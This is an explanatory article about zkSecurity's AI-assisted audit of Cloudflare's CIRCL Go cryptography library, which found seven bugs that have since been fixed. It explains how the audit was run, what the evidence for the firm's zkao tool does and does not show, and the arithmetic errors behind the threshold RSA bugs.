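# The seven bugs that zkSecurity's AI audit found in Cloudflare's CIRCL cryptography library

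## What CIRCL is and what zkSecurity reported

CIRCL is an open-source cryptography library maintained by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. On 7 July 2026, the security firm zkSecurity reported seven bugs in it. AI models had found the bugs, people at the firm had checked them, and Cloudflare had already fixed all seven. *AI meets Cryptography 1*, the firm's account of the work, describes bugs of very different severity. One let anyone with a key read messages that an access policy should have kept from them. Another gave wrong results only when a fairly large group of people shared a signing key.

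The fixes are "upstream", meaning Cloudflare corrected CIRCL's own source code. A program that uses CIRCL keeps its old, flawed copy until its developers update to a newer version.

### The library

CIRCL (Cloudflare Interoperable Reusable Cryptographic Library) is a collection of cryptographic primitives written in Go, a programming language Cloudflare uses for much of its server software. Primitives are building blocks, such as signature schemes and key exchanges, that programmers combine into complete systems.

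*Introducing CIRCL* (Kwiatkowski and Faz-Hernández, 2019) explains why Cloudflare built the library and published its code. Cloudflare wanted its cryptographic code in one place, where it is easier to hold it all to the same engineering standards. It also wanted to help other people try out new algorithms and proposed standards. Go already had packages for the common algorithms, and CIRCL was meant to supplement them with faster versions of some and with algorithms that few people used yet but might need later. The work on faster versions began after Cloudflare noticed that signatures on one elliptic curve, P-384, took up 99% of processor time when its servers validated certain certificates. An engineer wrote an optimized version that made the curve operations ten times faster, and that code went into CIRCL.

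At first, the less common algorithms were mostly post-quantum, meaning designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. The collection has since grown considerably. Cloudflare's *package circl*, the documentation for the April 2025 release, lists the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, along with threshold signatures, attribute-based encryption and several kinds of zero-knowledge proof. None of the seven bugs is in a post-quantum algorithm.

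Cloudflare offers CIRCL "as-is, and without a guarantee", warns that the code may change, and recommends caution before using it in a production application, because part of the content is experimental. This disclaimer appeared in the 2019 announcement, and the Linux distribution Debian still repeated it in its description of the August 2026 version. It covers code that may have hardly any users as well as code that carries live traffic at enormous scale. In a conference talk, Faz (2024), who co-wrote the announcement, called CIRCL the "cornerstone library" for the quantum-resistant algorithms running in Cloudflare's worldwide network.

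In mid-May 2026, Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source packages, counted 6,861 packages and 2,787 code repositories that depend on CIRCL. The service warns that these counts may include duplicates, and it had probably not updated them since 2025, when one of its pages showed the same figures. More importantly, the counts include all users of the library, whether or not they use the affected parts. Many of the repositories on the 2025 page are plug-ins for Terraform, a tool for configuring servers, and few of those are likely to use attribute-based encryption. Nobody has published a count of the programs that call the affected parts.

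Security flaws had also been found in CIRCL before the July report. By May 2026 the index listed five security advisories, one of them a duplicate. They concerned a timing leak in the post-quantum algorithm Kyber, missing checks on the elliptic curve FourQ, a wrong calculation on P-384, and careless handling of random numbers. The random-number advisory, which GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Cloudflare/Circl package* dates to 2023, affected the same attribute-based encryption code in which zkSecurity later found its most serious bug.

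### The firm and its product

zkSecurity audits cryptographic software for a living. Its list of published audits runs from July 2023 to June 2026 and consists largely of blockchain projects, among them Solana's confidential transfers and the consensus code of the Aleo network. Its specialty is the zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why.

zkSecurity also sells an AI auditing product, zkao, which repeatedly scans a codebase and reports suspected bugs. The firm launched it on 7 February 2026, at first only for Circom, a specialized language for zero-knowledge proofs (*zkao*, 2026). On 24 July, seventeen days after the CIRCL report, it opened zkao to more customers, who now buy credits to spend on scans (*zkao 2.0 is here*, 2026). The CIRCL report is partly an advertisement for zkao. It recommends the product by name, explains that the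 firm uses such experiments to build a benchmark for it, and ends by inviting other maintainers to get in touch.

Anyone can check the bugs by comparing the old and new code, which are both public. zkSecurity also reports that most of the findings earned payments from Cloudflare's bug bounty program. The firm's claims about zkao, which it sells, are harder to check. For example, it says the current version consistently reproduces all seven bugs, but there is no independent evidence for this.

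### The seven bugs

The bugs are in five components:

- Threshold RSA lets a group hold a signing key jointly, so that a set number of members must cooperate to produce a signature.
- A DLEQ proof (the letters stand for discrete-logarithm equality) shows that the same secret exponent links two pairs of numbers.
- BLS signatures are digital signatures that a program can combine, many into one short one.
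- HPKE, or Hybrid Public Key Encryption, is a standard way to encrypt a message to a public key.
- CP-ABE, ciphertext-policy attribute-based encryption, attaches a policy to each message, and only keys whose attributes satisfy the policy can decrypt it.

| No. | Component | Bug | AI severity | Cloudflare severity | Found by | Fix commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threshold RSA (`tss/rsa`) | Rounding error in the calculation of key shares | Critical | Low | Opus 4.6 + skills | `f7d2180` |
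| 2 | DLEQ proofs (`zk/qndleq`) | Prover could choose the security level of its own proof | High | Low | Opus 4.6 + skills | `757dde4` |
| 3 | BLS signatures (`sign/bls`) | No check that the messages in a batch differ | Medium | High | Opus 4.6 + skills | `9798df7` |
| 4 | DLEQ proofs (`zk/qndleq`) | Hash ignored the minus sign of a number | High | Low | Opus 4.6 + skills | `19848a5` |
| 5 | HPKE (`hpke`) | Skipped check for a missing shared key | Medium | Medium (duplicate) | GPT-5.3 + skills | `a3b4fa3` |
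| 6 | Threshold RSA (`tss/rsa`) | Overflow and wrong division when combining signatures | High | Medium | Opus 4.6 + skills | `751e372` |
| 7 | CP-ABE (`abe/cpabe/tkn20`) | One half of an "AND" condition received the whole secret | Critical | Critical | zkao | `def2fd3` |

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 are models from Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively. "Skills" are written instructions from zkSecurity's experts that guided the models' search. The last column gives the short code that identifies each commit, which is a recorded change to the source code. In bug bounties, a "duplicate" is a flaw that another report has already covered.

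Cloudflare rated one of the seven bugs critical (the CP-ABE bug), one high, two medium and three low. The AI's ratings differ from Cloudflare's on five of the seven, partly because Cloudflare was judging the effect on its own live services. For example, the summary at the top of zkSecurity's post describes bug 1 as "a critical float64 precision loss in threshold RSA", but "critical" is the AI's rating. Cloudflare rated the bug low because the conditions that trigger it seldom occur in practice.

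### How long the flaws could have stood

The release notes limit how old the bugs can be by showing when the affected features were added. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of circl*, which reproduces the notes, HPKE was added in v1.1.0, CP-ABE in v1.3.0, and BLS signatures and the affected DLEQ proofs in v1.3.8. (The v1.3.0 notes also mention DLEQ proofs, but those belong to `zk/dleq`, a separate package for elliptic curves in which zkSecurity reported no bugs.) Threshold RSA must have been added by v1.3.2, which corrected the size of its signatures.

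Debian's *News for package golang-github-cloudflare-circl* gives approximate release dates, since Debian tends to pick up a new version within days. Debian added v1.3.2 in March 2023 and v1.3.8 on 27 April 2024. By the time of the report, the BLS and DLEQ code had been public for a little over two years, CP-ABE and threshold RSA for more than three, and HPKE for more than four. These are maximum ages for the bugs, because later edits could have introduced them and the release notes do not show when the faulty lines were written.

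The flaws can remain in other software until its developers upgrade CIRCL. The 2025 page from Ecosyste.ms lists automatic requests to upgrade CIRCL in individual projects, and a large share of them propose moving from v1.3.7, released around the start of 2024, to v1.6.1, released in April 2025. Those projects were more than a year behind, but v1.3.7 predates the BLS and DLEQ code, so it cannot contain bugs 2, 3 or 4. Debian added v1.6.4 on 30 June 2026 and v1.6.5 on 9 August. zkSecurity identifies the fixes by commit, not by release number, so a developer who wants to be sure that either version includes them has to look for the seven commits.

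### Three ideas behind the bugs

**Secret sharing** means splitting a secret into pieces, called shares, so that only permitted combinations of shares recover it. The usual method hides the secret in a polynomial. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

$$f(x) = 7 + 3x.$$

Person 1 gets $f(1) = 10$, person 2 gets $f(2) = 13$ and person 3 gets $f(3) = 16$. If persons 1 and 3 meet, they know two points on the line, and two points fix a line. They extend it back to $x = 0$ and read off the secret:

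$$f(0) = \tfrac{3}{2}\cdot 10 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 16 = 15 - 8 = 7.$$

This step is called Lagrange interpolation. The weights $\tfrac{3}{2}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ depend only on which people take part, and they are often fractions even though every share is a whole number. Person 1 alone is stuck, because a line through a single point can have any slope. A slope of 6 would make the secret 4, and a slope of 1 would make it 9. (Real schemes work with remainders after division by some large number, which prevents a lone share from giving even a hint.)

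To require three people, the dealer uses a parabola, which has an $x^2$ term. To require $t$ people, the dealer needs a polynomial whose highest term is $x^{t-1}$, and such powers get large quickly. The method also has no built-in way to detect a wrong share. If person 2 had received 14 by mistake, persons 1 and 2 would have calculated a secret of 6, with no sign that it was wrong.

Sharing a secret is simpler when everyone has to take part in recovering it. One person gets a random number $r$, and the other gets the secret minus $r$. If the secret is 7, the shares might be 52 and −45, which add up to 7. Neither share is useful alone, as long as $r$ is random. CP-ABE uses this kind of split for policies that require two attributes together.

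In a proof system, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The verifier is in practice a piece of code that returns "accept" or "reject". The system has **soundness** if the verifier will not accept a proof of a false statement, except with negligible probability. For example, a toy DLEQ statement is that the exponent that turns 2 into 8 also turns 5 into 125. This is true because the exponent is 3 in both cases, but it would be false with 25 in place of 125. Anyone can check numbers this small, but cryptographers use numbers for which nobody knows a practical way to work out the exponent, so the verifier has to rely on the proof. If soundness fails, a dishonest prover can get the false statement accepted, and any software that relies on the verifier will treat it as true.

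*Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* (2022), by Trail of Bits, another security firm, describes three steps that many proof systems share. The prover commits to a random value, the verifier answers with a random challenge, and the prover computes the proof from the commitment, the challenge and the secret. The prover must not be able to predict or influence the challenge, because a cheating prover who knows it in advance can choose a commitment to suit it. A guess is right half the time if the challenge has only two possible values, but almost never if it has $2^{128}$. Trail of Bits found seven codebases in which a mistake with the challenge let an attacker forge proofs. In most of them, the mathematical design was sound but the programmers had departed from it, as also happened with CIRCL's DLEQ proofs.

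**Integer types** matter because each can hold only a limited range of numbers. Go's `int64` type stores a whole number in 64 bits, up to about $9.2 \times 10^{18}$. The product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20 fits. Multiplying that by 21 gives about $5.1 \times 10^{19}$, which does not fit, so Go returns −4,249,290,049,419,214,848 without an error message. The `float64` type, for numbers with a decimal point, can hold much larger numbers but has only 53 bits of precision. Above $2^{53}$, about nine quadrillion, it rounds some whole numbers, so $2^{53} + 1$ becomes $2^{53}$.

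Neither limit matters for most programs. But an RSA key typically involves numbers of more than 600 digits, and a single wrong digit spoils the result. For such numbers Go has a third type, `big.Int`, which can hold an integer of any size but is slower. CIRCL's threshold RSA code used `big.Int` for its large numbers but did two intermediate calculations in the smaller types, which caused bugs 1 and 6.

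## How the audit was run

CIRCL was one of more than 200 cryptography projects that zkSecurity scanned with AI models in the months before its July report. The firm chose the projects from the most-downloaded cryptography packages. It hoped to find bugs and to learn how well the models did this kind of work.

### Three setups

The firm used up to three setups on a project, in this order:

1. A general AI model with a simple prompt.
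2. A general AI model with skills, the written instructions from the firm's experts.
3. zkao, but only on important projects where a model had already found a real bug.

In the third step, the firm tested whether its product, zkao, would find the same bugs without help. It says that in most cases zkao found all of them and some more serious ones. But the firm made this comparison on projects it already knew had bugs, so the result is a poor guide to how zkao would do on an unfamiliar codebase.

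*AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026), zkSecurity's account of a later audit, describes how the first two setups work on a typical cryptography library. The model runs inside a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex, a program that lets the model open files, run commands and start helper agents. The main agent gives each helper one folder, containing a single cryptographic primitive. The helper reads a fairly small amount of code, applies only the relevant skills, and writes its findings to a text file. The main agent then combines the files. The process needs little human steering.

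CIRCL is well suited to this approach, because each primitive has its own folder and a helper can understand most of them without reading the rest of the library. (It worked badly on OpenVM, the subject of that later audit, where the parts depend on each other much more.)

*Circom-Auditor* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a skill as a package of instructions and reference material that an agent loads when a task requires it. Most of it is ordinary text describing a workflow, and it can include small scripts for the agent to run. The first skill zkSecurity published, in August 2026, is for the Circom language, so the firm did not use it on CIRCL's Go code, but it gives some idea of how detailed these instructions can be.

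The Circom skill begins with a script that lists the files to audit and maps their dependencies. Seventeen helpers then read the same code with different assignments. Six look for well-known mistakes in the language, and another six each focus on one class of bug. Two ignore the lists of known mistakes. One of these tries to violate every assumption the code makes, and the other can attack the code in any way. The last three look for bugs that fall between the categories.

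Next, the agent removes duplicates and asks four questions about each suspicion: can someone carry out the attack, can the faulty state occur, could a dishonest prover exploit it, and would it do real harm? A fresh agent then gives the remaining suspicions another sceptical review. The report lists any suspicion without a concrete attack as a lead, not a finding.

zkSecurity credits none of the seven CIRCL bugs to the simple prompt. Perhaps the simple prompt found none of them. Or perhaps it found some, and the firm credited the run with skills because its reports were better. The firm names only one finder for each bug and has not published the results of the two setups side by side, so the CIRCL audit does not show how much the skills helped.

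### From candidate finding to bug report

The models produced candidate findings. For each of the seven bugs, people at the firm then confirmed that the flaw was real, checked whether an attacker could exploit it, shortened the proof of concept where necessary, and reported the bug to Cloudflare. Shortening matters because an AI-written proof of concept can run successfully without proving anything, as Chaliasos and Pham found when they tried to use such programs as an automatic test. A short program is much easier to review than a long one with its own helper functions and hidden assumptions.

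Bug 6 is two unrelated errors that the AI had combined into one finding. The staff submitted it that way "out of respect for the agent's work".

Cloudflare receives reports through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outside researchers to find security flaws. Under the version of Cloudflare's rules dated 13 February 2026, a report has to include steps that reproduce the problem and a realistic attack scenario, including what the attacker needs beforehand and gains. Cloudflare rejects the output of automated security tools unless a proof of concept demonstrates a specific vulnerability, so zkSecurity could not simply have forwarded the AI's output. Cloudflare aims to respond within five business days and to finish its own triage within five more.

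When several people report the same flaw, Cloudflare pays only the first, so zkSecurity presumably earned nothing for the HPKE bug, which Cloudflare marked as a duplicate. That fits zkSecurity's statement that "most" of the findings earned bounties. The firm has not disclosed the amounts.

Cloudflare also asks researchers to wait while it fixes a problem, which it aims to do within 90 days, and zkSecurity did so.

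### Which model found which bug

Claude Opus 4.6 with skills found five of the bugs, and GPT-5.3 with skills found the HPKE bug. After confirming these six, zkSecurity ran its product zkao on the same library to look for more, and zkao found the CP-ABE bug.

The firm used the two general models as a pair. *AI meets Cryptography 3* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes the same arrangement in the audit of another Go library, bron-crypto: one model searches for bugs, the other independently checks its findings, and then they swap. On CIRCL, both models had the same skills and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task), but Opus 4.6 found most of the bugs, while GPT-5.3 mostly confirmed what Opus had found.

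In the first scan, Anthropic's model seemed better at finding cryptography bugs and OpenAI's better at checking them. A few weeks later, zkSecurity repeated the scan with the successors, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and the roles were more or less reversed. GPT-5.4 found more bugs, and Opus 4.7 was useful only for checking them.

The firm has not yet explained why this happened or published how many bugs each model found in the second scan, so it is hard to tell how large the reversal was. The skills may have suited Opus 4.6 unusually well. Chaliasos and Pham observe that the strongest models respond differently to different forms of guidance, and that a setup needs continual adjustment to stay effective. If the skills did favor Opus 4.6, the reversal may partly reflect how well one set of instructions suited each model, as well as how good the models were.

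All four models now have successors. By August 2026 Chaliasos and Pham were testing their Circom skill with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

### What zkao is

zkao is not an AI model. Chaliasos and Pham call it a "purpose-built harness around the models", where a harness is the software that decides what a model reads, what task it gets and what happens to its answers. A skill is also a way to direct a model, but it consists of instructions for a general coding agent and can cover only what that agent manages to explore in a single run. zkSecurity says that zkao searches much more systematically.

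The firm had built an earlier tool of this kind, SnarkSentinel. zkSecurity's *Bug Hunt*, published in July 2025, describes its development. The first version, a short prompt followed by all the relevant code, gave poor results. When the developers included only the code around a known bug, the model sometimes found it, which suggested that the extra code had been hurting its results. So they let the model request files as needed. Later they added an agent that surveyed the whole codebase and divided it into small areas, each with its own security agent.

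The process is simpler for a zkao customer. According to zkSecurity's launch announcement, the customer connects a code repository once, and zkao scans it on a schedule, on request, and whenever better models come out or the firm adds bug patterns from its own audits. The firm says it repeats scans because one scan may easily miss a bug that the next one finds. zkao filters out findings it has already reported, and its reports give the location of each problem and a recommended fix.

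Some readers of the CIRCL report were still unsure what zkao was, and one asked whether it was a language model. Someone who works on zkao replied that using it is basically like ordering an audit, where the customer clicks a button and gets a report about nine hours later. The only published scan time, for OpenVM, is close to that, at a little over nine and a half hours. zkSecurity has not said how long zkao spent on CIRCL.

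It has said little about what happens during those hours. Chaliasos and Pham mention one procedure, called `cryptopsy`, in which zkao goes back and forth between the code and the academic literature behind it, including known attacks. They have left the details for a future post.

Customers can also give zkao a configuration file, `zkao.md`. In it they state which code is in scope, how severe they consider different problems, and their threat model, meaning who might attack the system and what those attackers can do. zkSecurity's *Bringing Aleo and Leo into zkao* (2026) describes an audit of a system for distributing humanitarian aid. Over several scans, 14 of zkao's 33 findings were false positives, and eight of those described attacks that the threat model excluded. When the firm scanned again with a well-written `zkao.md`, zkao produced two false positives.

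This is encouraging, but the two numbers are hard to compare because the 14 came from several scans combined and the two apparently came from one. The firm also does not say how many real bugs the last scan found, so readers cannot check whether the file also made zkao miss real bugs.

#### How strong is the evidence for zkao?

zkSecurity says the current zkao consistently reproduces all seven bugs. This claim warrants caution because the firm already knew about the bugs, and it does not say how many times it ran the test or what success rate it counts as consistent.

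The models may also have had access to the fixes. When Chaliasos and Pham tested their Circom skill on known bugs, they deleted the record of past code changes and switched off web access so that the models could not look up the answers. zkSecurity mentions no such precautions for CIRCL.

The CP-ABE bug is better evidence, because nobody at zkSecurity knew about it when zkao found it. It was also the only one of the seven that Cloudflare rated critical, and zkSecurity credits neither of the earlier setups with finding it. But it is only one bug, and zkSecurity does not say which models zkao was running at the time. zkao might have found it because of the harness, a newer model or a longer search.

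In *Looking for a cryptography audit?* (2026), a zkSecurity co-founder calls zkao the best tool available for finding cryptography bugs in real codebases, but says it is "not a replacement for a real audit" by human auditors.

### How many candidates there were

zkSecurity collected more than a thousand candidate findings from the 200-odd projects. It says triage is now its biggest bottleneck, because its experts check every bug before reporting it and the firm does not yet fully trust its automatic triage. It therefore started with popular projects that have active maintainers. Many of the other candidates are presumably still unreviewed.

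zkSecurity had already found in 2025 that sorting out SnarkSentinel's false positives took more time than any other part of the research.

For CIRCL, the firm says only that there were "many" candidates and that seven were worth reporting. This leaves out the number a maintainer would most want to know before using such a tool, which is the share of its findings that are real:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{real bugs among the candidates}}{\text{all candidates}}$$

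zkSecurity has not published enough to tell how many candidate bugs the models produced for CIRCL, so the audit's precision is unknown. Seven real bugs would mean a precision of 50% if there were 14 candidates and 5% if there were 140. A maintainer would have to read about two reports to find one real bug in the first case and about twenty in the second. A reader asked online for a rough count, and the zkao developer who replied did not give one.

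The figures for the whole project do not help much. A thousand candidates from 200 projects averages about five each, but CIRCL had at least seven, so it was above average by an unknown amount. The false-positive rate from the aid-distribution audit, 14 out of 33, is for a different kind of code and for zkao, whereas general models with skills found six of the seven CIRCL bugs.

The numerator, seven, is also uncertain because it counts only the findings that zkSecurity thought worth reporting. Other candidates could have been real but trivial, and the firm does not say whether it checked every candidate for CIRCL.

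A second measure of accuracy is recall, the share of a library's real bugs that an audit finds. Recall can't be calculated for this audit because nobody knows how many bugs CIRCL contained, and there may have been more than seven. *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* (Chaliasos, 2026) reports that zkSecurity's AI audits missed some bugs that the firm found later, but it does not name the projects.

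zkSecurity has also not published the prompts it used on CIRCL or the cost of the scans. Without the prompts and skills, other researchers cannot repeat the experiment to see whether the same models would find the same bugs. And without the cost, including the hours its experts spent on false positives, they cannot compare the price of finding these seven bugs with that of an ordinary audit.

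## Threshold RSA: two arithmetic errors that produced wrong keys and signatures

Bugs 1 and 6 are both in `tss/rsa`, CIRCL's package for threshold RSA. Bug 1 could give some members of a signing group wrong key shares, and bug 6 could make the software combine correct shares incorrectly. Both are errors in CIRCL's arithmetic. The underlying cryptographic design is sound, and *Practical Threshold Signatures* (Shoup, 2000) proved that its signatures are as hard to forge as ordinary RSA signatures, under standard assumptions.

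### How a group signs with RSA

An RSA key has a public part, consisting of the numbers $N$ and $e$, and a private exponent $d$. To sign a message, the signer turns it into a number $x$ and then calculates $y = x^d$, keeping only the remainder after division by $N$. Anyone can check the signature by raising $y$ to the power $e$ and taking the remainder again, which should give $x$.

In threshold RSA, a dealer splits the private exponent $d$ among $n$ members so that no member holds $d$ itself and any $t$ of them can sign together. Each signer computes a partial signature without communicating with the others. Someone then combines the partial signatures into an ordinary RSA signature, which standard RSA software can verify.

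The dealer hides $d$ in a polynomial whose other coefficients are random:

$$f(X) = d + a_1X + a_2X^2 + \dots + a_{t-1}X^{t-1}.$$

Member $i$ receives the share $s_i = f(i) \bmod m$, where $m$ is a secret number that the dealer calculates from the prime factors of $N$. A toy example in Cloudflare's test file *rsa_threshold_test.go* has three members, two of whom must sign, with $m = 55$, $d = 37$ and $a_1 = 33$. Member 1 gets $(37 + 33) \bmod 55 = 15$. Members 2 and 3 get 48 and 26.

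Members could recover $d$ from these shares by Lagrange interpolation, but then whoever did the calculation could sign alone. The combiner instead interpolates in the exponents. It raises each partial signature, which is a power of $x$, to the right coefficient and multiplies the results. Multiplying powers of $x$ adds their exponents, so the combiner gets a power of $x$ that involves $d$ without seeing $d$.

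The coefficients are difficult to use because they can be fractions, such as $\tfrac{3}{2}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ for members 1 and 3. Someone who knew $m$ could still divide by 2 using remainders, but anyone who knows $m$ can work out the private key. *Efficient e = 3 Threshold RSA via Integer Coordinates for Intel SGX* (Ng and Lau, 2026) describes this as a fundamental obstacle for threshold RSA. According to Shoup, earlier designs needed larger shares, extra rounds of communication or much more complicated algebra to get around it.

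Shoup's own solution is to multiply every coefficient by $\Delta = n!$, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. This always gives a whole number, because the denominator of member $j$'s coefficient divides $j!\,(n-j)!$, which in turn divides $n!$. In the toy example $\Delta = 6$, so the coefficients become 9 and −3, and

$$9 \cdot 15 - 3 \cdot 26 = 57 \equiv 2 \pmod{55}.$$

The combiner should now have $\Delta d$ instead of $d$, and indeed $6 \cdot 37 = 222$ also leaves a remainder of 2.

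In the full scheme, member $i$'s partial signature is $x_i = x^{2\Delta s_i}$. Writing $\lambda_i$ for the scaled coefficients, the combiner calculates

$$w = \prod_i x_i^{2\lambda_i} = x^{4\Delta^2 d}.$$

The extra factor $4\Delta^2$ is public, and it shares no prime factor with $e$ because Shoup requires $e$ to be a prime larger than $n$. The combiner can therefore use the extended Euclidean algorithm to turn $w$ into the signature $x^d$.

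### Bug 1: wrong shares from the dealer

To calculate member $i$'s share, the dealer's software needs powers of $i$ up to $i^{t-1}$. The polynomial's coefficients were `big.Int` values, but the code calculated the powers with a Go function that works in `float64`, then converted the result to `int64`. zkSecurity attributes the bug to the limited precision of `float64`, but the limited range of `int64` also contributes.

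The first limit is $2^{53}$, above which `float64` has to round some whole numbers. For example, $3^{34}$ is 16,677,181,699,666,569, but `float64` can hold only even numbers at that size, so the result is off by at least one. The wrong number still fits in `int64`, so the cast does not change it.

The second limit is the `int64` maximum, about $9.2 \times 10^{18}$. Above it, the cast cannot give the right answer even if the `float64` value is exact.

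| Power | Approximate size | Exact in `float64`? | Fits in `int64`? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3^4$ | 81 | Yes | Yes |
| $3^{34}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ | No | Yes |
| $20^{16}$ | $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ | Yes | No |
| $100^{26}$ | $10^{52}$ | No | No |

The last two are zkSecurity's examples. $100^{26}$ exceeds both limits. $20^{16}$ is also far above $2^{53}$, but `float64` can hold it exactly. It equals $2^{32} \cdot 5^{16}$, and `float64` stores powers of two separately, so its 53 bits of precision only have to cover $5^{16}$, which takes 38 bits. The calculation fails at the cast because the number is about 70 times too large for `int64`, so a more precise floating-point type would not have fixed this case.

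The code multiplies the power by one of the polynomial's huge random coefficients, so an error of one in a 17-digit power makes the share wrong by a random number about as long as that coefficient.

The number of members affected depends mostly on the threshold. In zkSecurity's example, 27 of 100 members must sign. Members 1 to 4 get correct shares, since even $4^{26} = 2^{52}$ is small enough to need no rounding. Member 5's highest power has to be rounded, and from member 6 onwards the highest power is too large for `int64`. So 96 of the 100 shares are wrong, and no group of 27 can produce a valid signature.

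With lower thresholds, the bug appears only in larger groups. If ten members must sign, member 61 is the first to receive a wrong share. If five must sign, the group needs nearly 10,000 members before any share is wrong. This fits Cloudflare's low rating for the bug.

When they do occur, the dealer sees no error message, and the problem appears only when members try to sign. zkSecurity says that combining the partial signatures then either fails or works with shares that look fine but don't reconstruct the intended key. By then the dealer may have deleted the original private key, since a key is split so that nobody holds all of it. The group might then have to replace the key.

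Cloudflare fixed the bug by switching to Horner's method, which a comment in the old code had already suggested, and by keeping the whole calculation in `big.Int`. Horner's method rearranges a polynomial so that no separate powers are necessary:

$$a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3 + a_4x^4 = a_0 + x(a_1 + x(a_2 + x(a_3 + xa_4))).$$

The software uses Horner's method, which starts with the last coefficient, then repeatedly multiplies by $x$ and adds the preceding coefficient. One of Cloudflare's tests uses the coefficients 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with $x = 3$, modulo 11. The calculation starts at 5. The next step gives $5 \cdot 3 + 4 = 19$, which reduces to 8, and the remaining steps give 5, 6 and 8, which is the test's expected result.

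Changing the type from `int64` to `big.Int` makes the results correct. Horner's method would still have overflowed in `int64`, and the old method would have worked in `big.Int`, though with more multiplication.

### Bug 6: wrong coefficients when combining

Bug 6 is in the other half of the scheme, where the combiner calculates the coefficients. For signer $j$, the coefficient before scaling is a fraction. Its numerator is the product of $(0 - j')$ over all the other signers $j'$, and its denominator is the product of $(j - j')$ over the same signers. CIRCL calculated both products in `int64`, divided the numerator by the denominator, and then multiplied the result by $\Delta$. This calculation has two independent faults.

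The products can overflow `int64`. If members 1 to 21 sign, the numerator for member 1 is $2 \cdot 3 \cdots 21 = 21!$, which wraps around to about $-4.2 \times 10^{18}$. The denominator is $20!$, about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, which fits. The true coefficient is 21, but the code computed a small negative number.

zkSecurity says the overflow begins at about 21 players. The products run over the people who sign, however, and higher member numbers make them grow faster. In a group of 100, eleven signers are enough if they are members 90 to 100.

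CIRCL divided the numerator by the denominator before multiplying by $\Delta$. Shoup's guarantee is that the numerator times $\Delta$ is divisible by the denominator, which may not be true of the numerator alone. Because CIRCL used integer types, dividing first discarded any fractional part.

zkSecurity illustrates this with five members, of whom 1, 3 and 5 sign, and works out the coefficient for member 1. Here $\Delta = 5! = 120$, and all three coefficients come out wrong:

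| Signer | Numerator | Denominator | Exact fraction | Correct: multiply by 120, then divide | Faulty: divide, then multiply by 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(-3)(-5) = 15$ | $(-2)(-4) = 8$ | $\tfrac{15}{8}$ | 225 | $1 \cdot 120 = 120$ |
| 3 | $(-1)(-5) = 5$ | $(2)(-2) = -4$ | $-\tfrac{5}{4}$ | −150 | $-1 \cdot 120 = -120$ |
| 5 | $(-1)(-3) = 3$ | $(4)(2) = 8$ | $\tfrac{3}{8}$ | 45 | $0 \cdot 120 = 0$ |
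| Sum | | | 1 | 120 | 0 |

The sums are a useful check. Every share contains $d$ exactly once, so the coefficients have to add up to 120 if the result is to contain $120d$. With the correct coefficients it does, and the random parts cancel:

$$225f(1) - 150f(3) + 45f(5) = 120d.$$

With the faulty ones,

$$120f(1) - 120f(3) = -240a_1 - 960a_2.$$

The private exponent has dropped out completely. What remains is a combination of the dealer's random coefficients, which is no use for signing.

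This fault can occur even with small numbers. In a scheme with three members and a threshold of two, it can break signing by members 1 and 3, because neither of their coefficients is a whole number. Members 1 and 2 can still sign together, as can members 2 and 3.

zkSecurity says the division is inexact whenever the signers' numbers are not consecutive, which is slightly too strong. Members 1, 3 and 4 have the coefficients 2, −2 and 1, so the faulty order does them no harm. Of the ten possible groups of three in a 3-of-5 scheme, five get correct coefficients and five don't. To the people using it, such a scheme would seem to work or fail depending on who turned up.

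Cloudflare's fix moves the whole calculation to `big.Int` and multiplies by $\Delta$ before dividing. Both changes are necessary, because members 1 and 3 would still have been unable to sign with larger integers alone, and reordering alone would not have fixed the overflow.

### What the failures do

Both bugs mainly prevent a group from signing. A wrong share or coefficient produces a signature that fails verification against the public key. zkSecurity does not describe a way to use either bug to forge a signature or learn the private key.

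Bug 6 leaves the members' shares intact, so a group that could not sign before can sign with the same shares once the combiner runs the corrected code. Bug 1 puts wrong numbers into the shares themselves, so upgrading does not fix them and a dealer has to issue new ones.

CIRCL omits one of Shoup's safeguards, but that safeguard would not have caught either bug. In Shoup's scheme, each member attaches a proof that their partial signature is correct, so that a dishonest member cannot spoil the result unnoticed. Cloudflare's *RSA Threshold Signatures*, the package's introduction, explains that CIRCL leaves out this verification, so corrupted members can prevent the others from signing. Members prove correctness against verification keys that the dealer calculates from the shares. If the dealer's software gets a share wrong, the verification key matches the wrong share and the proof still succeeds.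 The proofs would also miss bug 6, which occurs after the partial signatures would have been verified.

### Why the tests passed

CIRCL had tests for all of these calculations. In version 1.6.1, from April 2025, Cloudflare's tests check the polynomial, the coefficients and the complete signing process, with much of the expected arithmetic written out in comments. The inputs just happen to avoid every failure:

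- The polynomial test goes up to $3^4 = 81$, far below both limits.
- The coefficient test uses members 1 to 5 and checks only member 3, whose numerator and denominator are 40 and 4. These divide exactly, so the order of operations makes no difference.
- The complete signing tests use three members and a threshold of two, and always sign with the first two keys. Signing with the first and third would have exposed the division fault.

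The comment on the coefficient test divides first ($40/4 = 10$) and then multiplies by 120, the same order as in the faulty code. Whoever wrote it apparently thought that order was correct, so the test was unlikely to reveal the mistake. The signing tests checked the finished signature with Go's ordinary RSA verifier, so they would have caught the error if they had used a different pair of signers.

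Small examples suit tests because people can check them by hand. But they are likely to use consecutive members starting at 1, and the coefficients for consecutive members are always whole numbers. A test of every pair of the three members would have been just as small and would have failed on one pair.

### Two faults in one finding

The AI agent reported the overflow and the early division as one finding, so zkSecurity's seven bugs contain eight separate faults. zkSecurity sees this as a sign of a wider weakness in the AI, which collects true observations but doesn't always explain how they relate or try to combine them into a more serious attack. The firm says it has seen the same pattern elsewhere and that zkao has new procedures for linking separate issues, but it gives no details.

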